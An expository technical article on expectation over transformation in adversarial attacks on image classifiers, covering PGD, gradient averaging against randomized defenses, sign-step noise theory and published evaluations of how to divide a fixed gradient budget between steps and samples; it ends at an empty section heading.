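# Expectation over transformation in adversarial attacks: gradient noise, compute cost and attack success

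## Adversarial attacks and why some average their gradients

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and return a score for each class on a fixed list. Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label and x + δ is the altered version. The attacker must keep the change δ within a perturbation budget ε, which is usually too small for a person to notice. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the overall size of the change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest change very little.

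An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with many closely related classes, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may mean little. Papers report either attack success rate (the share of inputs the model first classified correctly on which the attack achieves its aim) or adversarial accuracy (the share of attacked inputs the model still classifies correctly). Lower adversarial accuracy means a stronger attack.

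Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and how any defense works, and can compute gradients through both the model and the defense. If the defense makes random choices, this attacker knows how likely each choice is but not which one the defense will make next. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target's gradients, so they compute the adversarial example on another model, the surrogate, and hope that it fools the target too. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a transfer attacker who knows roughly what architecture and training data the target uses.

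### Projected gradient descent

White-box attacks need a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's scores depart from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows this gradient in small steps:

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\left(x^{i} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^{i}), y)\right)\right)$$

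Here xⁱ is the picture after i steps, f(xⁱ) is the classifier's scores for it, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the picture. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. PGD-k is an attack with k such steps. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that class.

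Using the sign of the gradient follows from the ℓ∞ constraint. Over a small enough region, the loss is close to a linear function of the pixel values, and a linear function reaches its maximum over a cube at a corner. The signs of the gradient's components give that corner. The older fast gradient sign method moves there in a single step of size ε, while PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

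PGD works well enough on an ordinary classifier that the number of steps is nearly the only thing to decide. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions. But their classifiers always gave the same output for the same input.

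### Averaging before the sign

A randomized defense randomly changes the input or the model for each prediction. One defense that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined resizes the picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it with zeros, at random positions, to 331. The transformation t_θ depends on a random choice θ, so the gradient that an attacker computes at any step belongs to one value of θ. For example, the gradient may point towards a picture that fools the classifier at a width of 312 pixels, but the next prediction may use a width of 305.

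Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss over all the values θ might take. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, write the resulting update in a form that makes the comparison with PGD easy:

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\left(x^{i} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\left(f(t_{\theta_j}(x^{i})), y\right)\right)\right)$$

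At each step, the attacker draws m random values θ₁ to θₘ, computes a gradient for each, averages the gradients and then takes the sign of the average. This is called EOT-m, and with m = 1 it is a single-gradient attack. The order matters because averaging first takes the size of each gradient into account. Suppose three draws give one pixel the gradients 0.2, 0.1 and −0.9. Their average is −0.2, so the attacker lowers the pixel value. A majority vote among the signs would raise it, because two of the three gradients are positive, and would ignore that the loss depends far more on this pixel in the third draw.

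What the attacker wants is the gradient of the expected loss, and what the formula estimates is the expected value of the gradient. The two are equal:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[L(f(t_\theta(x)), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\nabla_x L(f(t_\theta(x)), y)\right]$$

If θ can take only finitely many values, as with the random resizing, the expected loss is a sum of ordinary losses weighted by constant probabilities, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients. If θ varies continuously, like an angle of rotation, the sum becomes an integral. Moving the gradient inside the integral is valid if the probabilities do not depend on x and the loss changes with x at a bounded rate and without jumps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner state the identity without conditions, which is normally safe for random crops, rotations and rescalings.

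Averaging gradients over random draws does not always give the gradient of the expected output. Stochastic activation pruning, another defense in the same study, switches off neurons at random, with odds that depend on how active each neuron is. Changing the picture therefore changes the odds, and the average gradient leaves out that effect. The attack still worked, with 10 draws per step. Rounding causes a worse failure. If random noise spread evenly between −½ and ½ is added to a number and the sum is rounded to the nearest whole number, the expected result is exactly the original number, so its slope is 1. But the rounding function is flat between its jumps, so almost every draw has slope 0, and the average stays at 0 however many draws are taken.

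Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around the flat slope of such steps. The attacker runs the defense unchanged on the forward pass, so the classifier receives the rounded picture. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth function that has similar outputs. If the defense returns something close to its input, as JPEG compression does, the replacement can be the identity function, which has slope 1. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

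BPDA and EOT combine readily. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a survey of attacks on thirteen defenses, is too broad a label for what matters here: 

one attack in that paper (2020) will do as an example. The defense drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture by a method without a usable gradient. The attackers approximated the gradient 40 times with different random choices of pixels and followed the average. Averaging of this kind reduces the scatter between draws, but it leaves the error of the stand-in where it was.

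An attacker can seldom compute the full expectation, so they estimate its gradient by averaging the gradients from m independent random draws. This estimate is unbiased for any m, so even a single draw is right on average. A larger m reduces the gradient variance, i.e. how widely the estimates scatter around the expected gradient. The attacker needs fresh draws at each step. The original evaluation of the random-resizing defense used an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that this attack overfitted to those patterns.

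### Three reasons to average

EOT began with physical objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, started from the observation that adversarial pictures tend to stop working once somebody photographs them from another angle or in other light. The classifier in this case is not random at all. The randomness stands for the conditions under which a camera will see the object, and the attacker has to guess at their distribution T. For a target class y′ the attacker maximizes

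$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y' \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, \lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\right]$$

where x is the object's surface pattern, x′ the altered pattern and t(x′) a rendered view of it. The first term is the log-probability of the target class, averaged over views. The second replaces the fixed budget ε with a penalty, of weight λ, on how different the two patterns look once rendered, measured in a color space (LAB) in which distances roughly match what people perceive. With this method the team 3D-printed, among other things, a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle.

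A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the method to attack randomized defenses and broke several that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in a version that cites concurrent work of this kind, applied the same average, over 10 draws, to networks that label every pixel of an image. With a randomized defense, the defender sets the distribution of transformations and the attacker knows it. The attacker's objective is the defended model's expected loss, E_θ[L(f(t_θ(x)), y)], and averaging over more draws estimates it more accurately.

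The defender may average as well. The defense in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) classifies several randomly transformed copies of each input and averages the class probabilities; other defenses take a majority vote. According to the appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, one prediction is enough for most defenses with little randomness, while those with the most randomness vote over 500 or more. The attacker doesn't need to use as many predictions. In that paper's main experiments, the defense voted over 500 predictions, but the attack took its gradients from the underlying random classifier, without the vote.

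Some attacks on randomized defenses average quantities other than the gradients. *Stochastic Security* (2020), for example, averages the classifier's raw scores over the draws and computes one loss from the result. Because the loss is not linear in the scores, its gradient generally differs from the average of the separate gradients, so two attacks with the same m can follow different directions. With the usual cross-entropy loss, averaging the separate gradients gives more weight to draws the classifier already gets wrong, whereas averaging the scores first weights the classes in the same way for every draw.

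Transfer attacks average for yet another reason. A perturbation computed on a surrogate may exploit details of that model, or of the exact way it resizes its inputs, which the target does not share. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) therefore averages the surrogate's loss over random resizes and crops:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\left(f_{\text{surrogate}}(t_j(x)), y\right)$$

The attacker chooses these transformations in the hope that a perturbation that works under them will also work on a different model. Neither the target nor the physical world has to apply them. The formula doesn't include the target's own loss, so even a perfect estimate of this average could be a poor guide to the target. With a physical object, any mismatch is between the simulated views and the real ones. Against a randomized defense whose distribution the attacker knows, the average loss has no such mismatch.

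That last distinction is open to challenge. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that EOT against a random defense is itself a transfer attack, because the defense makes a fresh draw at test time and the best perturbation for that draw differs from the best one on average. This is a fair point about any single prediction, but an attacker who cannot foresee the draw cannot optimize for it, so it is reasonable to measure the share of draws on which the attack succeeds.

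### Counting gradients

Every draw requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so Gao and colleagues measure the strength of an attack by k × m, the total number of gradient computations per input. By this measure, 100 steps with one draw each have the same strength as one step with 100 draws, but their running times can differ. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* explains in its appendix that hardware with enough spare memory can process all m draws of a step in parallel, so the attacker waits for only k rounds. Steps have to run one after another, because each starts where the previous one ended.

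Researchers disagree about whether the extra computing time EOT requires should matter. *MOAT* (2026), a defense for image models against attacks that slow them down, lists as an advantage that an attacker would need EOT and would therefore spend more time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already rejected this kind of argument, on the grounds that a defense is no more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. They are right about a determined attacker. However, researchers who test defenses have limited computing time, and if they use it badly they will report a defense as stronger than it is.

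In *DRIFT* (2025), PGD became stronger as the number of draws per step, m, rose from 5 to 10 to 20. At ε = 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws cut adversarial accuracy by a further 6.34 percentage points. All other settings stayed fixed, so the attack with 20 draws also used twice as many gradients as the attack with 10. Doubling the number of steps, k, instead might have worked as well or better. Finding the best way to divide a fixed number of gradients between steps and samples requires a comparison that holds k × m constant.

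## How the sample count changes the gradient and the sign step

What an attacker gains from extra draws depends on how noisy a single gradient is. Let g be the gradient of the expected loss at the current picture, and let G₁ to Gₘ be the gradients from m independent draws. Each Gⱼ equals g plus an error that averages to zero. The total variance V is the expected squared length of that error, which is the same as the sum of the variances of all the gradient's entries. Squaring the error of the average produces m squared terms and many cross terms, but the cross terms average to zero because the draws are independent. This leaves

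$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} G_j - g \right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\cdot mV = \frac{V}{m}$$

The typical length of the error is the square root of this, √(V/m), so halving the error takes four times as many draws, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

Direction matters more than length here, since the attacker sets the length of each step separately. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Write r = V / ‖g‖² for the variance relative to the squared length of the true gradient. The inner product of the averaged gradient with g is ‖g‖² on average, and the expected squared length of the averaged gradient is ‖g‖² + V/m. Hence

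$$\cos \approx \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert^2 + V/m}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/m}}$$

The approximation is good if the noise is spread over many pixel values, because the noise then has nearly the same length in every draw and is nearly perpendicular to g. It can be poor if most of the noise is in a few pixel values.

If r = 9, the error of a single draw is typically three times as long as g. The cosine is about 0.32 with one draw, 0.71 with 9 and 0.95 with 81, so the first eight extra draws add 0.39 and the next 72 add only 0.24. If r is well below 1, even a single draw points roughly in the direction of g, and averaging helps little.

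### The sign of an average

Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. If the expected gradient for a pixel value is a tenth of the gradient's standard deviation across draws, and the noise is normal, the average of m draws has the right sign with probability Φ(0.1√m), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 54% for one draw, 62% for 10 and 84% for 100. Like r = 9, these numbers are illustrative and were not measured on any attack.

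A sign that is right 54% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, but a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and small advantages add up. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, worked out how they add up for a method of training neural networks. SignSGD moves every weight of the network by a fixed amount in the direction that the sign of its gradient indicates. The randomness comes from the choice of training examples, and the batch size, the number of examples behind each gradient, plays the part of m. For an attacker, who wants the loss to rise, their inequality becomes

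$$\text{expected rise in loss} \;\geq\; \alpha\sum_i |g_i|\,(1 - 2P_i) \;-\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_i L_i$$

if the projection is left out. Here gᵢ is the expected gradient of pixel value i, Pᵢ is the probability that the step gets its sign wrong, and Lᵢ limits how sharply the loss curves in that direction. A wrong sign costs progress in proportion to |gᵢ|, so mistakes on pixel values that hardly affect the loss are cheap.

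If every pixel value behaved like the one above, a step with one draw would achieve 8% of the gain from perfect signs, ignoring curvature. Ten draws would achieve 25% and a hundred draws 68%. Ten steps with one draw each would achieve about 80% of the gain from one perfect step, over three times as much as a single step with 10 draws. This assumes that the gradient barely changes over those steps and that ε is large enough to allow them. Under symmetric noise, an attack can therefore do much of its averaging over successive steps.

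### Noise that points the wrong way

Athalye and colleagues argued that ordinary attacks fail against randomized defenses because a single sample misestimates the true gradient. A single-sample gradient is correct on average, but taking its sign can introduce a bias.

Suppose the gradient of one pixel value is −1 with probability 0.9 and +19 with probability 0.1. The mean is +1, so the attacker should raise the value. But a step that uses the sign of a single draw lowers it 90% of the time, which gives an average sign of −0.8. Taking more such steps moves the value further in the wrong direction on average. If the attacker averages 10 draws before taking the sign, one +19 is enough to make the average positive. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the average sign is about +0.3. The average sign first becomes positive at seven draws and reaches about +0.92 at 100.

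This example is also only an illustration, but the problem is known from the theory of signSGD. Bernstein and colleagues use a similar case, +50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, to show that a majority vote among signs can fail because adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. They also point out that averages of the values themselves start to look normally distributed after a few tens of samples, even with a distribution this skewed.

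Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give a counterexample based on the same mechanism. They minimize x/4 for x between −1 and 1 with a random gradient that is +4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The true slope is positive, so x should fall, but signSGD with a fixed step size raises it on average. They concede that a larger batch may still allow convergence. The arithmetic of their example shows that the improvement need not be steady. The average of three draws has the right sign 58% of the time, but the average of six has it only 47% of the time, because one +4 outweighs two −1s but not five. A small increase in m can therefore make a sign step worse if the noise is skewed.

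### What the convergence theory requires

How many draws rule this out, whatever the shape of the noise? Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of a single draw for pixel value i. A sign can only be wrong if the error is at least as large as |gᵢ|, and Bernstein and colleagues bound the probability of that:

$$P_i \leq \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}\,|g_i|}$$

The bound is loose. For the pixel value with a ratio of 0.1, it is at least 1 until m passes 100, so it rules nothing out before then. Their paper also uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity falls far to one side of its mean. For an average of m draws, the inequality gives Pᵢ ≤ 1 / (1 + m gᵢ²/σᵢ²), so the sign is right more often than not once m exceeds σᵢ²/gᵢ². That threshold is 36 for the pixel value with the rare +19 and 75 for the counterexample with +4 and −1.

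The main convergence theorem in *signSGD* sets the batch size equal to the number of steps. An attack with 100 steps would have to average 100 draws at each step, or 10,000 gradients per input, which is too many for most evaluations. For small batches, the noise must also be symmetric about its mean and have a single peak. A lemma in the appendix shows that even one draw then has the right sign more than half the time, but Bernstein and colleagues left fully extending the theorem to small batches for future work.

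They also checked this condition by plotting histograms of the noise for randomly chosen weights, from one network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and another on ImageNet. The histograms looked roughly symmetric with one peak. But each gradient was averaged over 128 or 256 training images and taken with respect to the network's weights, while an EOT attack differentiates with respect to pixels and may use 10 draws or fewer. If the defense chooses among a few very different transformations, the gradients could easily fall into separate clusters, so an attacker should check some draws before assuming the noise is symmetric.

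Averaging over more draws cannot fix every failure of sign steps. In another counterexample from Karimireddy and colleagues, with two variables and no randomness, every sign step moves the variables by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their sum therefore never changes, and the method never reaches the minimum. More draws would not help, because the gradient is already exact. The method fails because the sign step discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

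On their smooth counterexample, signSGD gets stuck in the same way, but only because it uses one random gradient at a time. From the same starting point, the sign of the full gradient leads towards the minimum, and averaging enough random gradients would recover that sign. They generalize this case in a theorem that assumes a batch size of 1 and data points whose signs all follow one pattern or its exact opposite. Under those conditions, signSGD almost surely fails to converge, whatever the step sizes.

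Neither result shows that sign attacks work badly in general. If the loss is close to linear within a small ℓ∞ budget, an attacker needs only the correct sign of each gradient component. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* reports that attacks with signed gradients were much stronger than attacks with raw gradients.

As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose error feedback, which stores the difference between the full gradient step and the step actually taken, and adds it to the next step. With error feedback, signSGD converges at the same rate as ordinary gradient descent, without larger batches. The proof covers unconstrained minimization, so it does not extend directly to PGD.

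### Three measures of spread

An evaluator can measure how noisy a defense's gradients are by drawing m gradients at the same image and comparing them. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* uses three measures. Per-dimension variance is the total variance divided by the number of pixel values. Cosine similarity is the average cosine between each gradient and their mean. Sign agreement is the percentage of entries in which a single gradient has the same sign as the mean.

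The paper computes all three after taking the sign of each single-draw gradient, and finds that they are highly correlated. For variance and cosine the link is exact. If every entry is +1 or −1, the definitions imply

$$\text{cosine}^2 = 1 - \frac{m-1}{m}\times\text{variance}$$

so these two measures carry the same information. A variance of 0.97, which the paper reports for its baseline EOT attack, corresponds to a cosine of about 0.17 when m is large. If all pixel values were equally noisy, each sign would agree with the majority about 59% of the time.

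The three measures can give conflicting results on raw gradients. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 but changes neither the cosine nor the signs, so raw variance means little until it is divided by ‖g‖², as in r. The cosine can also mislead. Bernstein and colleagues minimized a simple quadratic function of 100 variables and added noise with a standard deviation of 100 to only the first entry of the gradient. The cosine is usually low because the noisy entry is so much larger than the other 99, but the signs of those 99 are all correct, and signSGD made faster progress than ordinary gradient descent. Sign agreement is the most direct of the three measures for a sign attack, though it gives a pixel value with a tiny gradient the same weight as one that decides the classification.

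Small samples also inflate the measured agreement, because each gradient is included in the mean it is compared with. Ten vectors of random signs, for example, each have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with their mean. Comparisons between attacks should therefore use the same number of draws.

### Draws in the attack and draws in the prediction

The true gradient describes the average classifier, but the defense makes its prediction with new random draws. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analyzed the draws used for the gradient together with those used for the prediction. Like the attack in *Stochastic Security*, their attack usually averages the network's outputs before computing the loss, instead of averaging separate losses.

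Consider a classifier whose scores are linear in the input. Its margin against a wrong class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one, and the attack succeeds if any margin falls below zero. Däubener and Fischer prove that, along the attack's direction, the margin reaches zero at a distance of

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\lVert h\rVert \cos\varphi}$$

where h is the gradient of the margin for the draws used in the prediction, and φ is the angle between the attack's direction and the one in which that margin falls fastest. If the cosine is zero or negative, no distance is enough. They compared this condition with actual results for a network trained on FashionMNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing), and it predicted adversarial accuracy well for small perturbations. A version for curved score functions was too loose to be useful.

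The earlier approximation extends to this setting if g and r now refer to the margin. With m draws in the attack and v in the prediction,

$$\cos\varphi \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+r/m)(1+r/v)}}, \qquad \lVert h\rVert \approx \lVert g\rVert\sqrt{1+r/v}$$

Averaging more predictions helps the attacker by bringing the two directions closer together, but hurts the attacker by the same factor by shortening h. The terms with v therefore cancel in the product, leaving ‖g‖ / √(1 + r/m). Däubener and Fischer prove without the approximation that they cancel on average. At r = 9, an attacker with one draw needs a perturbation about 3.2 times as long as an attacker who knows g exactly. With 9 draws, the factor is about 1.4.

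Their experiments largely support this. They attacked six networks with a single gradient step under an ℓ2 budget, using 100 draws, and varied v from 1 to 100. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and source of randomness | Clean, v = 1 | Clean, v = 100 | Attacked, v = 1 | Attacked, v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, Bayesian weights | 83.0 | 85.2 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| FashionMNIST, infinite mixture | 79.2 | 85.7 | 44.7 | 48.0 |
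| FashionMNIST, input noise, variance 0.05 | 87.0 | 88.6 | 36.2 | 35.9 |
| FashionMNIST, input noise, variance 0.1 | 85.8 | 88.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout 0.3 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 42.6 | 42.8 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout 0.6 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 47.2 | 47.0 |

The Bayesian network and the infinite mixture both draw their weights at random but learned the distribution differently. Dropout switches off random parts of a network. Five of the six adversarial accuracies moved by less than one point. The sixth, for the infinite mixture, rose by 3.3 points, but its accuracy on clean images rose by 6.6 points, so the extra predictions probably corrected mistakes unrelated to the attack.

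The number of draws in the attack mattered much more. Däubener and Fischer tried 1, 5, 10, 100 and in some cases 1,000, and adversarial accuracy fell as the number rose. The cosine rose too, but it stayed below 1 even with the most draws. They conclude that an attacker can reduce the advantage of randomness but never remove it. This is true of the angle to any particular prediction, but their own result about v limits how much that angle matters. An attacker who knew g exactly would lower the average margin as fast as against a fixed classifier with the same average scores. The network's protection would then have to come from a small g or a large margin.

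Their measurements also give a rough estimate of r. For the FashionMNIST networks, they report the length of the mean gradient and the average standard deviation of its 784 entries, one per pixel. Squaring that standard deviation, multiplying by 784 and dividing by the squared length gives about 1 for the two networks with input noise, 3 for the Bayesian network and 28 for the infinite mixture. These are probably underestimates, because the square of an average standard deviation is less than the average variance. Taken at face value, they imply that going from one draw to 10 would raise the cosine with the true gradient from 0.51 to 0.88 for the Bayesian network, but only from 0.18 to 0.51 for the infinite mixture. An attack with the same m on both would therefore be a weaker test of the infinite mixture.

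Most of these attacks took a single step, so each extra draw also increased the total number of gradients. Däubener and Fischer found the same trend with PGD over 100 steps, but they note that an iterative attack takes new draws at every step, so it may need only a few per step.

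## More samples per step or more steps: tests on randomized defenses

An attack that computes one gradient per step still averages gradients over successive steps. If each step barely changes the image, ten consecutive single-draw gradients are noisy estimates of nearly the same expected gradient. Ten short steps along them lead to about the same place as one long step along their average, which is the step EOT-10 takes. The short steps have a small advantage because each gradient is computed at the latest image, while EOT-10 computes all ten at its starting point.

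### Dividing a fixed number of gradients

Optimization theory makes this precise for a simpler problem. Suppose somebody minimizes a smooth convex function, i.e. one shaped like a bowl, by following noisy gradients for T steps. Let D be the distance from the starting point to the minimum, and β the fastest rate at which the gradient changes from place to place. Let σ be the typical length of the error in a single gradient, so that σ² is the total variance V. With a suitable step size, a standard bound on how far the result lies above the minimum is, on average and up to constant factors,

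$$\frac{\beta D^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The first term is the error from starting far from the minimum, and the second is the error from noise. An attacker maximizes the loss instead of minimizing it, so for an attack the loss has to be concave rather than convex.

Now give the attacker C = k × m gradients. The attack has C/m steps, and averaging m draws cuts the typical error from σ to σ/√m. Putting both into the bound gives

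$$\frac{\beta D^2 m}{C} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}\,D\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{C}} = \frac{\beta D^2 m}{C} + \frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{C}}$$

The error is therefore of order m/C + σ/√C. The noise term does not depend on m because the lower noise per step exactly offsets the smaller number of steps.

The bound is smallest at m = 1, but often not by much. When m is below σ√C/(βD), the first term is smaller than the second, so averaging at most doubles the bound. If σ = βD and C = 1,000, this holds up to about 31 draws per step. An attacker who can process the draws in parallel may then prefer the larger m because the attack finishes sooner. Without noise, only the first term remains, and any draws beyond the first in each step are wasted.

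The best step size also depends on m. When noise dominates and C is fixed, the best multiplier for the raw gradient in theory grows in proportion to m. A sign step ignores the gradient's length, and the length of a noisy average shrinks as 1/√m, so the equivalent step size α grows only as √m. An attacker who goes from one draw to 10 with the same total compute should try steps about 3.2 times as long.

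### Where real attacks depart from the theory

The loss of a neural network is neither convex nor concave. Bounds of the same form exist for other smooth functions, but they only guarantee that the attack reaches a point with a small gradient, where the loss may still be low.

The bound also assumes that steps are right on average. Sign steps violate this assumption when the noise is skewed, as in the example with the rare +19, and in that case more steps cannot replace more samples.

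The bound also assumes a step size that suits the noise and the number of steps, but many attacks fix α in advance. A fixed α and the limit ε together restrict how much an attack can average over steps. In the earlier example, a single draw gives the correct sign for a pixel value 54% of the time. With ε = 8/255 and α = 1/255, the value reaches the limit after eight net steps in the right direction. Further correct steps then have no effect, but the next wrong one moves the value back.

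If the expected gradient stays constant, this random walk settles at an average of 43% of the way to the limit, and running it longer does not help. Halving α raises the average to 65% but takes roughly 200 steps, and α = 0.16/255 raises it to 88% but takes roughly 600. EOT-10, which gets the sign right 62% of the time, reaches 65% with α = 2/255 and 91% with α = 0.5/255. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from any real attack. They suggest that an attacker who uses fewer samples per step and more steps must also make each step smaller.

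### Published defenses attacked without EOT

Gao and colleagues first tested a defense that rotates each picture by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees, and found that it doesn't stop ordinary PGD. Many researchers had assumed that PGD would fail against randomized defenses without EOT, because earlier attackers had routinely used EOT against them. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ε = 8/255 and exactly 50 gradients per picture. PGD-10 with EOT-5 and PGD-50 with one draw per step both had a success rate of 100%, and both reached 99.0% in targeted attacks. Because both attacks were at or near the maximum, the results don't show which way of dividing the 50 gradients is better.

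They then took five defenses that other researchers had broken with EOT. They kept the original attack code, set m to 1, and changed only settings such as the number of steps and the step size.

| Defense | Gradients with EOT (k × m) | Step size | Success | Gradients without EOT (k × 1) | Step size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.0% |
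| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 200 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 = 5,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 500 | 0.1 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | 0.01 | 100% | 40,000 | 0.1/255 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 = 4,000 | 0.2/255 | 100% | 4,000 | 0.1/255 | 96.1% |

The cropping defense cuts 30 random patches out of each picture and takes a majority vote over their predictions. The single-gradient attack worked on one random patch at a time, but the defense still voted over 30. The detection defense flags pictures whose class scores react unusually to added noise, so the attacker has to fool the classifier and also make the scores react normally. Step sizes are comparable only within a row, because the attacks use different update rules.

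For the first three defenses, the single-gradient attack used 30, 150 and 10 times fewer gradients and lost at most one percentage point. The original attacks used far more gradients than they needed. But Gao and colleagues did not test EOT at the smaller budgets, so these rows can't show that one draw per step is the most efficient choice. The attack on activation pruning also used Adam, an optimizer that follows a running average of past gradients, so it explicitly averaged gradients over steps even with m = 1.

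Only the detection row compares equal budgets, and there EOT was 3.9 points ahead. Gao and colleagues say they did not tune the step size any further for that run, so a better step size might have closed the gap.

They explain the table's overall results by arguing that iterative attacks implicitly take an expectation across steps, which is enough when the defense has little randomness. They caution that the ablation doesn't invalidate EOT as a way to strengthen an evaluation. They recommend starting with a well-tuned standard attack and adding EOT afterwards, since this identifies the weakest attack that breaks the defense. In the same appendix, they criticize the evaluation of DiffPure, a defense based on diffusion models, partly because 100 steps with 20 to 30 samples each might be too few.

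### A noisier defense where averaging won

To find out when EOT does help, Gao and colleagues varied the amount of randomness. They combined seven values of k, from 10 to 1,000, with m = 1, 5, 10 and 20. For each combination, they tried step sizes of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4/255 and kept the best result.

The less random defense was the component of BaRT that adds noise of a randomly chosen type and strength. BaRT passes each picture through a random series of transformations. PGD-10 with EOT-10 and PGD-100 with one draw both came close to 100% success in targeted attacks, so this test could not show a benefit from EOT.

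The other defense was randomized smoothing, which adds normally distributed noise to every pixel and takes the majority vote of the resulting predictions. Its designers meant it to certify that no small change can alter a prediction, but Gao and colleagues used it because its noise level is easy to adjust. With a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, plain PGD performed well if it ran for more steps. With 0.5, EOT was better in every equal-budget comparison. Targeted PGD-100 with EOT-10 succeeded on 40.3% of pictures, while PGD-1,000 with one draw succeeded on 34.8%.

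Both attacks used 1,000 gradients per picture, so the bound for smooth convex problems would have predicted a small advantage for the single-gradient attack. The 5.5-point gap is probably not due to chance. With 1,000 test pictures, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and testing both attacks on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise than using separate samples would.

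Step sizes may explain part of the gap. At the lower noise level, Gao and colleagues found that PGD without EOT did best with small steps, while EOT needed larger ones. They conjecture that averaging makes the gradient reliable enough for a longer step. This agrees with the √m rule, but the smallest step they tried, 0.5/255, may have been too large for PGD without EOT. In the random-walk example, a single-gradient attack with that step stalls at 65% of the limit after about 200 steps, so most of a 1,000-step budget would achieve nothing. With a step of about 0.16/255, it would have reached 88%, close to EOT-10's 91%. If the single-gradient attack on randomized smoothing was still improving as the step size shrank to 0.5/255, an even smaller step could have narrowed the gap.

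Momentum also lets an attack carry information from step to step, and *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* used it to strengthen attacks on transformation defenses. Gao and colleagues deliberately left it out, so their result shows that EOT-10 beats plain PGD with one draw at this noise level, but not that it beats single-gradient attacks in general.

Targeted attacks also benefit more from EOT than untargeted ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that a stricter objective requires a more precise gradient. An untargeted attack can succeed by reaching any of many wrong classes, so it can succeed with a less precise gradient.

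Overall, they conclude that EOT helps only when a defense has "sufficient randomness". This is nearly circular as a rule for planning an attack, because they judge randomness to be sufficient when EOT helps. To know beforehand whether EOT will help, an attacker would have to measure the gradient noise itself, for instance through the ratio r = V/‖g‖².

### Averaging over a jagged loss

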